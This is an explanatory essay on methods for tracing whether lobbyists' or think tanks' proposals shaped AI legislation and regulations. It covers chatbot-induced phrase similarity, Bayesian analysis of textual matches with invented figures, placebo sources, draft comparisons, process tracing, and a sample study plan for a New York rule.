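For a law, the test is whether the wording comes with a duty and an agency that has the power and money to enforce it. For a bill that never passed, useful evidence includes whether the sponsor asked for a hearing or dropped the clause at the first objection. For a company policy, the best evidence is that the company accepted a burden, such as delaying a release or running a safety test that it hadn't run on earlier models.

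### Chatbots that give drafters similar phrases

Separate drafters used to be unlikely to write the same long sentence, but AI writing tools may have changed that. Legislatures have adopted these tools quickly. In a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, the share of legislative staff using AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025, according to the newsletter State of the Art. Pluribus News (2025) noted that most states had no official policy on how staff could use it. Hult reported that Kent Roe, a South Dakota representative, runs all his draft bills through the chatbot Grok, and that his colleague Scott Odenbach has asked it for first drafts. Both chambers of Congress have cleared members and staff to use chatbots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Stan wrote that outside groups also use chatbots to draft federal legislation.

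Studies of published documents have found more mixed results. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell older parliamentary texts from AI-written versions of them. They then applied it to newer written statements from the UK Parliament and motions from Sweden's, and found a steady rise in undisclosed AI use from 2022. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a commercial detector on about 3,000 documents from ten US and Chinese sources. By 2026, four of the ten showed significant signs of AI writing, but AI-related documents in the US Federal Register showed none. Their sample didn't include bills, and detectors can miss text that people have edited, so these results don't show how many AI bills people wrote with the help of chatbots.

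Chatbots could explain a match only if they also gave different people similar wording. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models in *Artificial Hivemind*. The average similarity between answers from different models was 71% to 82%, and some answers shared whole phrases. Two models from the same company produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that Jiang and colleagues had made the comparison too easy by using answers to unrelated requests as their reference, since those hardly resemble each other. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often,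 so part of the effect remained. But neither study included answers from people, and two lawyers who both had to define "frontier model" would also write similar things.

The requests were for things like metaphors and product descriptions, so these results make it plausible that chatbots create matches between bills, but they don't show how often. They also cast doubt on Roe's habit of asking Grok the same question ten times and trusting it if nine answers are very similar. Jiang and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even for questions with no single right answer. Similar answers from one model therefore don't independently confirm each other, and neither do similar bills whose drafters used the same chatbot.

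A chatbot can also pass on an advocate's wording. In an interview with McQue for *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, the law professor Ryan Calo pointed out that these models learn from existing laws. A model that has learned from SB 53 might reproduce its compute clause for a drafter who has never read the law. The drafter could truthfully deny having seen the source, but the wording would still be borrowed through the model.

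Some lawmakers use chatbots to look for text to borrow. Nick Hoheisel, a Kansas representative, told KMUW (2026) that he enters a bill's language to "see what other states have this language on the books". In Vermont, Representative Monique Priestley told McQue that AI tools had pointed her to a California law on data held by the state. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and introduced a bill based on the California law. Evidence that a drafter used AI therefore doesn't rule out ordinary borrowing.

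Researchers can test for a chatbot's role by asking several models from the time to draft the clause, many times and without web access, and counting how often the shared phrase appears. If a model trained before the advocate's paper was published often produces the phrase, the match is poor evidence of borrowing from that paper. If only later models produce it, the phrase may have reached the drafter through one of them. Companies retire old models, so researchers can't always run this test. Saved chats would be better evidence than the test, and probably better than an interview, since Odenbach couldn't recall which bills he had asked Grok to draft.

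### An illustration with invented probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how much a match should change a researcher's mind. For each explanation, the researcher multiplies its probability before the match by the chance of seeing a match if it were true, then divides by the total for all the explanations:

P(explanation | match) = P(explanation) × P(match | explanation) / total

All the numbers in this illustration are invented. The chance of a match is 0.8 if the drafter borrowed from the advocate, 0.7 if both texts used a common source, and 0.01 if the similarity is a coincidence. The table applies these figures to two sets of starting beliefs.

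| Explanation | Chance of a match | Equal starting beliefs | After the match | Skeptical starting beliefs | After the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing from the advocate | 0.8 | 33% | 53% | 20% | 43% |
| Common source | 0.7 | 33% | 46% | 30% | 56% |
| Coincidence | 0.01 | 33% | 0.7% | 50% | 1.3% |

For the skeptic, borrowing has a weight of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Dividing this by the total of 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.005 = 0.375 gives a probability of about 43%.

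The match nearly rules out coincidence in both cases, because it is 80 times as likely under borrowing as under coincidence. But it is only 0.8 / 0.7 ≈ 1.14 times as likely under borrowing as under a common source, so it is barely evidence for one over the other. The skeptic thought a common source more likely before seeing the match and still does. More matching sentences might not help if a common source would explain them just as well.

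Now suppose the law also repeats a misprint found in the advocate's paper but not in any known common source. If the chance of this is 0.5 when the drafter used the paper and 0.02 when the drafter used a common source, perhaps an undiscovered one, the misprint is 25 times as likely under borrowing. That makes it much stronger evidence here than another page of matching text, and it raises the skeptic's probability for borrowing from 43% to about 95%.

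The illustration leaves out the possibility that the advocate copied the law. A match would be about as likely in that case as if the law had copied the advocate, so only dates or other evidence could show which copied the other. The 95% is the probability that the law borrowed wording from the paper, but the law might have imposed the same duty without it.

### Influence that leaves no shared text

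Much of the help that Hall and Deardorff describe is advice. A lobbyist who tells a sponsor which colleague is wavering, or which clause will lose votes, can affect whether a law passes without writing any of it.

Lobbying may affect provisions that the lobbyist never asked for. Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, tested Hall and Deardorff's theory on US tariffs from 1989 to 2016. Industries received higher tariffs when they were located alongside other large industries that tended to lobby. Serlin and You argue that lobbying makes local legislators more influential, and that those legislators then protect other industries in their districts as well. They also found that legislators whose local industries wanted many tariff-relief bills sponsored more such bills for other industries. Searching those other bills for the lobbyists' own proposals would miss the connection.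 Tariffs are an unusually local subject, so the effect may be smaller for AI laws.

Advocates can also influence a law by getting text removed. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, and a researcher who compared only the final law with industry papers would find no matching text for that change. To trace a deletion, a researcher can start from earlier versions of the bill and look for letters that asked lawmakers to take the clause out. Such a letter is evidence of influence only if it came before the deletion, and even then the sponsor may have had other reasons for dropping the clause.

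Some proposals never become public. Stan reported that the House drafting office prepared 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, and that only 10,564 were introduced. Some of the remaining 20,000 or so were probably alternative drafts of the same bills. Others may be bills that someone persuaded a member not to introduce, and public bill collections don't include their text.

Rewording can also hide influence, intentionally or not. A sponsor who doesn't want colleagues to recognize a company's draft can now have a chatbot paraphrase it in seconds. Drafting offices also reword what they receive. One person who has advised the House office said that its lawyers spend more time fixing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them from scratch, and such extensive changes would remove much of an advocate's original wording. Priestley said that policy staff worry about lobbyists' AI-written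 amendments getting into bills without any legal review, though she knew of no case. If that happens, text searches will most easily find the proposals that lawyers checked least, because those keep more of their original wording.

### Why a missing match is weak evidence

How much a missing match matters depends on how likely a match was in the first place. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a group influenced a law. Influence would leave a match 30% of the time, and a match would turn up 10% of the time without any influence. If the search finds nothing, the probability of influence is

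0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 44%

The search has hardly changed anything. Finding a match would have raised the probability to 75%.

If a bill were a near-copy of a template, by contrast, a search would find a match perhaps 95% of the time. With the other figures unchanged, finding nothing would lower the probability of near-copying from 50% to about 5%. If the researcher searched the right versions, a missing match is therefore good evidence against near-copying but poor evidence against influence in general.

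Advocates can avoid having to produce a matching sentence by saying they gave crucial advice in private. The absence of a match doesn't support that claim, though. A group that makes it should be able to produce other evidence, such as a dated memo or a sponsor who remembers changing course after a particular meeting. If the sponsor's notes show that the decision came before the meeting, that counts against the claim far more than the missing match.

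## Study designs that test whether a proposal changed a text

A sponsor's dated notes can settle questions that matching text can't, but sponsors rarely share them, so researchers have looked for tests that rely mainly on public documents. These tests compare the law or rule with a stand-in for what it would have said without the proposal, such as an earlier draft.

### Comparing drafts before and after a submission

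If a government publishes a draft, receives a proposal and then publishes a second draft, a researcher can ask whether the edits moved the text toward the proposal. With any similarity score s, the movement is

movement = s(new draft, proposal) − s(old draft, proposal)

Subtracting the old score excludes wording that predates the proposal, such as SB 53's whistleblower protections. Scoring only the passages that changed also helps, because a few edits barely affect a long document's score.

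An edit can respond to a proposal without repeating its words. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from US banking regulation. Wells Fargo complained that a draft rule would make banks analyze their trading "on a transaction-by-transaction basis". In one exemption in the final rule, regulators replaced "purchase or sale" with a trading desk's "underwriting position". The edit addresses the complaint but shares no distinctive words with it, so a person or a language model has to judge what the edit does. The regulators attributed the concern to "a number of commenters", so they might have made the change without Wells Fargo's letter.

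*Comments that Count* (2026) uses this design on corporate governance rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The researchers used a language model to help identify what each commenter requested and whether the final rule moved that way. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025), which seems to describe the same project, reports that a letter from a public company brought 0.34 more "net aligned material changes" than a letter from an academic, or about one extra change for every three letters. The final rules also cited companies' letters 70% more often. But the comparison with academics doesn't rule out the possibility that companies asked for changes the SEC was already inclined to make.

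Judge-Lord (2022), in *Making Policy About Distributive Justice*, compared 13,179 pairs of draft and final rules from 40 US agencies, along with 42 million public comments. When groups raised concerns about who bears a rule's costs and who gets its benefits, the final rule was more likely to change to address them. But an agency can address a concern by discussing it without changing anyone's duties.

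The design's main weakness is its assumption that nothing else pushed the text in the same direction between the two drafts. A consultation invites everyone to comment at once, and private negotiations may be going on too. The design also misses advocates who succeed in keeping a draft unchanged, and Bertrand and colleagues point out that much lobbying aims to block change.

### Placebo sources

A placebo source is a document that shouldn't have affected the text, which the researcher scores in exactly the same way as the real candidate. It shows how much similarity, or movement, to expect without any influence. In this example, the scores are invented:

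| Document | Score against old draft | Score against new draft | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank's paper | 0.42 | 0.50 | +0.08 |
| Rival group's paper | 0.40 | 0.47 | +0.07 |
| Paper from a year after the law passed | 0.38 | 0.45 | +0.07 |

The new draft did move toward the think tank's paper, but it moved almost as far toward a paper that didn't exist yet. That second shift probably happened because the draft had become more detailed, which made it slightly more similar to everything on the subject. Only the 0.01 difference between the two shifts could be due to the think tank.

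With more placebos, a researcher can calculate how unusual the real source is:

p = (1 + k) / (1 + N)

N is the number of placebos and k is the number that score at least as high as the real source. If none of 19 placebos scores that high, p is 1/20, or 5%. Three or four placebos can't give a convincing result, however low they score.

The calculation assumes that the placebos would have scored about the same as the real source if neither had any influence. The placebos should therefore cover the same subject as the real source, in a similar style and at a similar length. For example, a model bill will resemble a law more than an essay will, regardless of who influenced the law.

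Good placebos are hard to find. A rival's paper may also have influenced the drafters, in which case the test understates the think tank's influence. A paper published after the law can't have influenced them, but it may quote the law, so the researcher should remove quotations before scoring it. The test also compares only the documents in the collection. If the think tank's paper and the law both drew on a source that is missing from it, the paper could match the law more closely than every placebo and still have had no effect.

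### Whose text did the states copy?

When a policy spreads between states, researchers can compare each new law with every earlier law and with the interest group's model bill. *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks* (Garrett and Jansa, 2015) did this for "Stand Your Ground" laws and for restrictions on insurance coverage for abortion. In both cases, an interest group's model bill was at the center of the resulting network of textual similarities. The model for the abortion laws came from Americans United for Life.

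This design assumes that the most similar text is the one the drafters used. The assumption is weakest when the model bill is itself a copy, as ALEC's was of Florida's law. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray 2018), a later study, reported a similarity of 0.88 between Oklahoma's law and Florida's, compared with the earlier study's 0.948 between Oklahoma's law and ALEC's model. If the two studies prepared the texts in the same way, Oklahoma's drafters probably worked from ALEC's version, but they might have copied Florida's law if ALEC's model had not existed.

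Hansen and colleagues extended the approach to nearly 400 laws on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They found model bills for six of the policies and none for the other six. They first modeled which states adopted a policy, then how closely each new law resembled the most similar earlier one. Similarity was about nine points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, for policies with a model bill.

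They acknowledged that this figure doesn't separate copying from the model and copying from other states that had used it. The 400 laws also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because whether a model bill exists varies only by policy, so the study in effect compares six policies with six others. Interest groups may also write models for policies that are easy to copy even without one. Finally, the method can miss private templates. Before Workday's draft leaked, a researcher using it would probably have recorded that no model existed.

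The study's main finding was that states whose legislatures had shorter sessions, smaller staffs and lower pay copied more. The predicted gap between New Hampshire and California was about 21 points. This fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free labor. So a close copy in a poorly staffed legislature may reflect the staff's workload more than the group's persuasiveness.

### Leaked proposals

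A group can choose which model bills to publish, so the public ones may not represent what it wants. A leak can partly solve this problem, as it did for Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*. Their classifier looked for bills that shared either a proposal's language or its underlying concept, so in principle it could also catch reworded proposals.

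The collection includes bills that failed as well as bills that passed, so it can be used to compare passage rates. The number of enacted bills linked to the lobbying group was about 15% of the number introduced. The percentages reported for all state bills imply an overall rate of roughly 17%. Bills based on the group's proposals therefore passed about as often as other bills, or slightly less often. A long list of enacted matches alone would have made the group look more successful. The group may still have been influential, since its proposals could have been harder to pass than most.

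The design assumes that the leaked set is reasonably complete and that a bill sharing a concept with a proposal came from that proposal. The second assumption is more doubtful, because legislators can think of a popular idea like a tax cut on their own. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin also found that legislatures with few staff and short sessions were more likely to introduce and enact these bills, which is consistent with Hansen and colleagues' result.

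Internal records can help if the group kept track of its own successes. Hertel-Fernandez, writing for LSE (2014), described using leaked ALEC documents to identify the states that enacted its bills in 1995 and the legislators who sponsored them. A researcher can test a text-matching program against such a list, though lobbying groups have reasons to exaggerate their successes even internally.

### Comments on draft rules

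US federal agencies are unusually convenient to study. The law generally requires them to publish a proposed rule, accept public comments and explain the final version. Commenters often suggest exact wording, and most of their letters are online.

*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) studied comments co-signed by several organizations on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favored recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organization, but not from coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. A companion study, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021), looked at groups representing women, people of color, Native nations and the poor. When these groups lobbied for their most disadvantaged members, working in a coalition did not by itself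 predict influence, but the coalition's diversity and money did.

These results are evidence of influence only if diverse coalitions don't simply form around better or more popular proposals. Such coalitions may well do so, since a proposal that very different organizations can all sign is probably easier for an agency to accept.

Bertrand and colleagues asked whether some of this apparent diversity is paid for. They collected comments from 2003 to 2016 by 892 large US companies and by 11,002 nonprofits that had received grants from corporate foundations. They compared each company-nonprofit pair with itself across years, which controls for any lasting agreement between the two. A pair was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had donated to the nonprofit that year or the year before. Their comments were also more alike, but only by 6% of a standard deviation, and that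 estimate is statistically weak.

The result most relevant to tracing is that an agency's discussion of a final rule was closer to a company's comment, by 16% of a standard deviation, when a recent grantee of the company had commented on the same rule. Among agencies that usually name commenters, the discussion also cited the company 33% more often. In one case, the Black Economic Council had recently received a grant from Wells Fargo and, like the bank, objected to the complexity of the trading rule.

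The study uses donations made after the comment period as a good placebo. These donations can't have paid for the comment, so if companies and nonprofits merely shared interests, later donations should predict the same patterns as earlier ones. In the strictest version of the test, earlier donations predicted joint commenting and later ones did not. Later donations also did not predict how similar the two comments were, but when the similarity analysis included both earlier and later donations, neither was generally significant.

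The main weakness is that Bertrand and colleagues compared comments with the agency's discussion of the rule, not with the rule itself, because they thought the legal text was too different in style. They wrote that their measure shows, at a minimum, that a company had the regulator's attention, but an agency may discuss an argument at length in order to reject it. The study also does not establish that nonprofits sell their opinions, because companies may fund like-minded nonprofits at the moment when it matters.

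Anyone tracing an AI law should check who funds the groups behind the other documents in the comparison. If five groups ask for the same exemption and one company funds four of them, they are not five independent sources, and none of the four groups' documents is a fair placebo for the company's own proposal.

### Process tracing

Process tracing reconstructs a single decision, whereas the designs above look for patterns across many texts. It uses dated drafts, emails, meeting records and interviews to check whether each step the claimed explanation requires took place.

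*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, divides the negotiations over the EU AI Act between June 2022 and December 2023 into three stages. It compares the drafts from each stage with companies' position papers and records of lobbying meetings. Large US companies lobbied intensively before June 2023, yet the planned rules for general-purpose models got stricter. The rules were weakened only after European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha became involved and France, Germany and Italy changed their positions.

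That sequence is good evidence against the simple theory that the companies that lobby most get what they want. It is weaker evidence that the European companies caused the change, because the governments had their own industrial ambitions and the negotiators were under pressure to reach a deal. Meeting records can show who met whom, but usually not what they said or whether it changed anyone's mind. Emails between the companies and their governments would be a better test.

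Political scientists classify evidence by how much its presence would support a claim and how much its absence would weaken it. A "hoop test" checks a condition that must hold if the claim is true, such as that the drafters could have seen the proposal before they wrote the clause. Failing the test rules the claim out, but passing it adds little support. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false, though its absence does little to weaken the claim.

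An error that appears in both texts is about the strongest evidence of copying that text alone can provide. In 2014, Missouri's legislature passed SB 508, which would have required background checks for people who help others enroll in health insurance. Like ALEC's model bill, it cited Public Law 92-554, which deals with alcohol abuse, instead of Public Law 92-544, which deals with criminal records. *Missouri governor vetoes health navigator limits* (Lieb, 2014) reports that Governor Jay Nixon vetoed the bill and blamed the error on copying from ALEC.

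Even this error doesn't prove where Missouri's text came from. According to Fischer's article on the veto for the watchdog site PR Watch, Nixon said that legislatures in other states had repeated the mistake, so Missouri could have copied one of them. ALEC's members voted on the model only in December 2013, so checking when the error first appeared in each text would be useful. Copying also wouldn't prove that the model influenced Missouri's policy. Missouri had already passed a licensing law for the same workers in 2013, so its legislators were interested in the subject before ALEC adopted its model. Arizona's version had the correct citation but could still have been copied, since someone there may have noticed the mistake.

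An unusual number, like an error, can help trace a text to its source. Many people could have independently chosen 10^26 operations as a compute threshold, but SB 1047's figure for later training, 3 × 10^25, is less obvious. An earlier paper that proposed 3 × 10^25 for that purpose would be a much better lead than one that proposed 10^26.

The best single document for showing influence would be a message in which a drafter explains a change of plan. For example, an official might write to an advocate, "We were going to leave this at 15 days, but your letter persuaded us to make it 72 hours," and the next draft might include that edit. An internal memo with the same explanation would be even better evidence, because an official writing to an advocate could be flattering them.

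### Which AI consultations publish enough

A full test needs at least two dated drafts, with named submissions in between. Few AI processes offer both:

| Process | Drafts | Submissions | Enough for a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, 2022–23 | Two drafts and a final version | Published by name | Yes, though the framework is voluntary |
| California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions, 2024–25 | Proposed, modified and final texts | Published by name, with the agency's replies | Yes |
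| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–25 | Three drafts and a final version | Not published as a set | Only with copies from participants |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Ten versions | Supporters named, some letters reprinted | Partly |
| White House AI Action Plan, 2025 | Final version only | Thousands published | No, because there is no draft to compare |
| Company safety policies | Successive versions | Usually none | No |

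The California agency's rules are the best completed case to study. The 2024 proposal covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision. The modified text of May 2025 covered only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. This change recalls the argument over Workday's "controlling factor". It would be a poor test of any one letter's influence, because many business groups and Governor Newsom had asked for narrower rules. Smaller changes that only one commenter requested would be better tests.

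The outcomes of those rules are already public, so they are more useful for practice than for a real prediction. New York may offer a better opportunity, because its new AI office can write rules under the RAISE Act from 2027. State law requires agencies to publish an assessment of the comments they receive on a proposed rule. Researchers may need to file a records request to get the letters themselves, or they can ask the commenters for copies.

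### A plan for a New York rule

Suppose the office proposes a rule on how developers must report safety incidents, and a think tank sends in a letter. A study tests whether the letter changed the rule. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Save the proposed rule and collect the letters.** Break every letter into specific requests, such as "count attempted theft of model weights as an incident". Set aside any request that appears in more than one letter or in the office's earlier documents. Say that this leaves 8 requests from the think tank and 40 from other commenters.
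2. **Choose the placebos.** The 40 other requests show how often the office accepts an idea that only one commenter raised. They should ask for changes of similar size, and their authors shouldn't share a funder with the think tank. Papers published after the revised rule can serve as a second set of placebos for any wording that matches.
3. **Record the prediction.** Before the revised rule appears, post the list of requests, the coding rules and the prediction on a public site that dates them. The prediction here is that the office will adopt at least 4 of the think tank's 8 requests, and a clearly higher share of them than of the other 40.
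4. **Code the edits blind.** Two people compare the old and new text for each request without knowing who made it. They decide whether the rule moved toward the request, moved away from it or stayed the same.
5. **Check the route.** For each adopted request, look for the office's explanation, emails and meeting records, and interview the staff who drafted the clause.

The office might adopt 4 of the think tank's 8 requests and 4 of the other 40. If it had picked those eight at random from all 48 requests, the chance that at least four would be the think tank's is about 2%. The real probability could be higher, because requests on related points may succeed or fail together.

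The claim fails if the office adopts no more than one of the eight edits, or if the think tank's success rate is no better than everyone else's. Two or three adoptions would be inconclusive. A dated memo showing that the office had settled on an edit before the letter arrived would refute the claim for that edit, regardless of the totals. The researcher should write down these rules with the prediction, because it is easy to find reasons afterward to count two adoptions as support.

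Even a clear success would not rule out the possibility that the think tank asked for changes it expected the office to make anyway. To account for this, the think tank could draft 16 requests and randomly choose 8 to send. The unsent requests would then show how often the office makes such changes without being asked by the think tank. Few advocates would withhold half their requests to a regulator, but some might agree to do so for minor edits.
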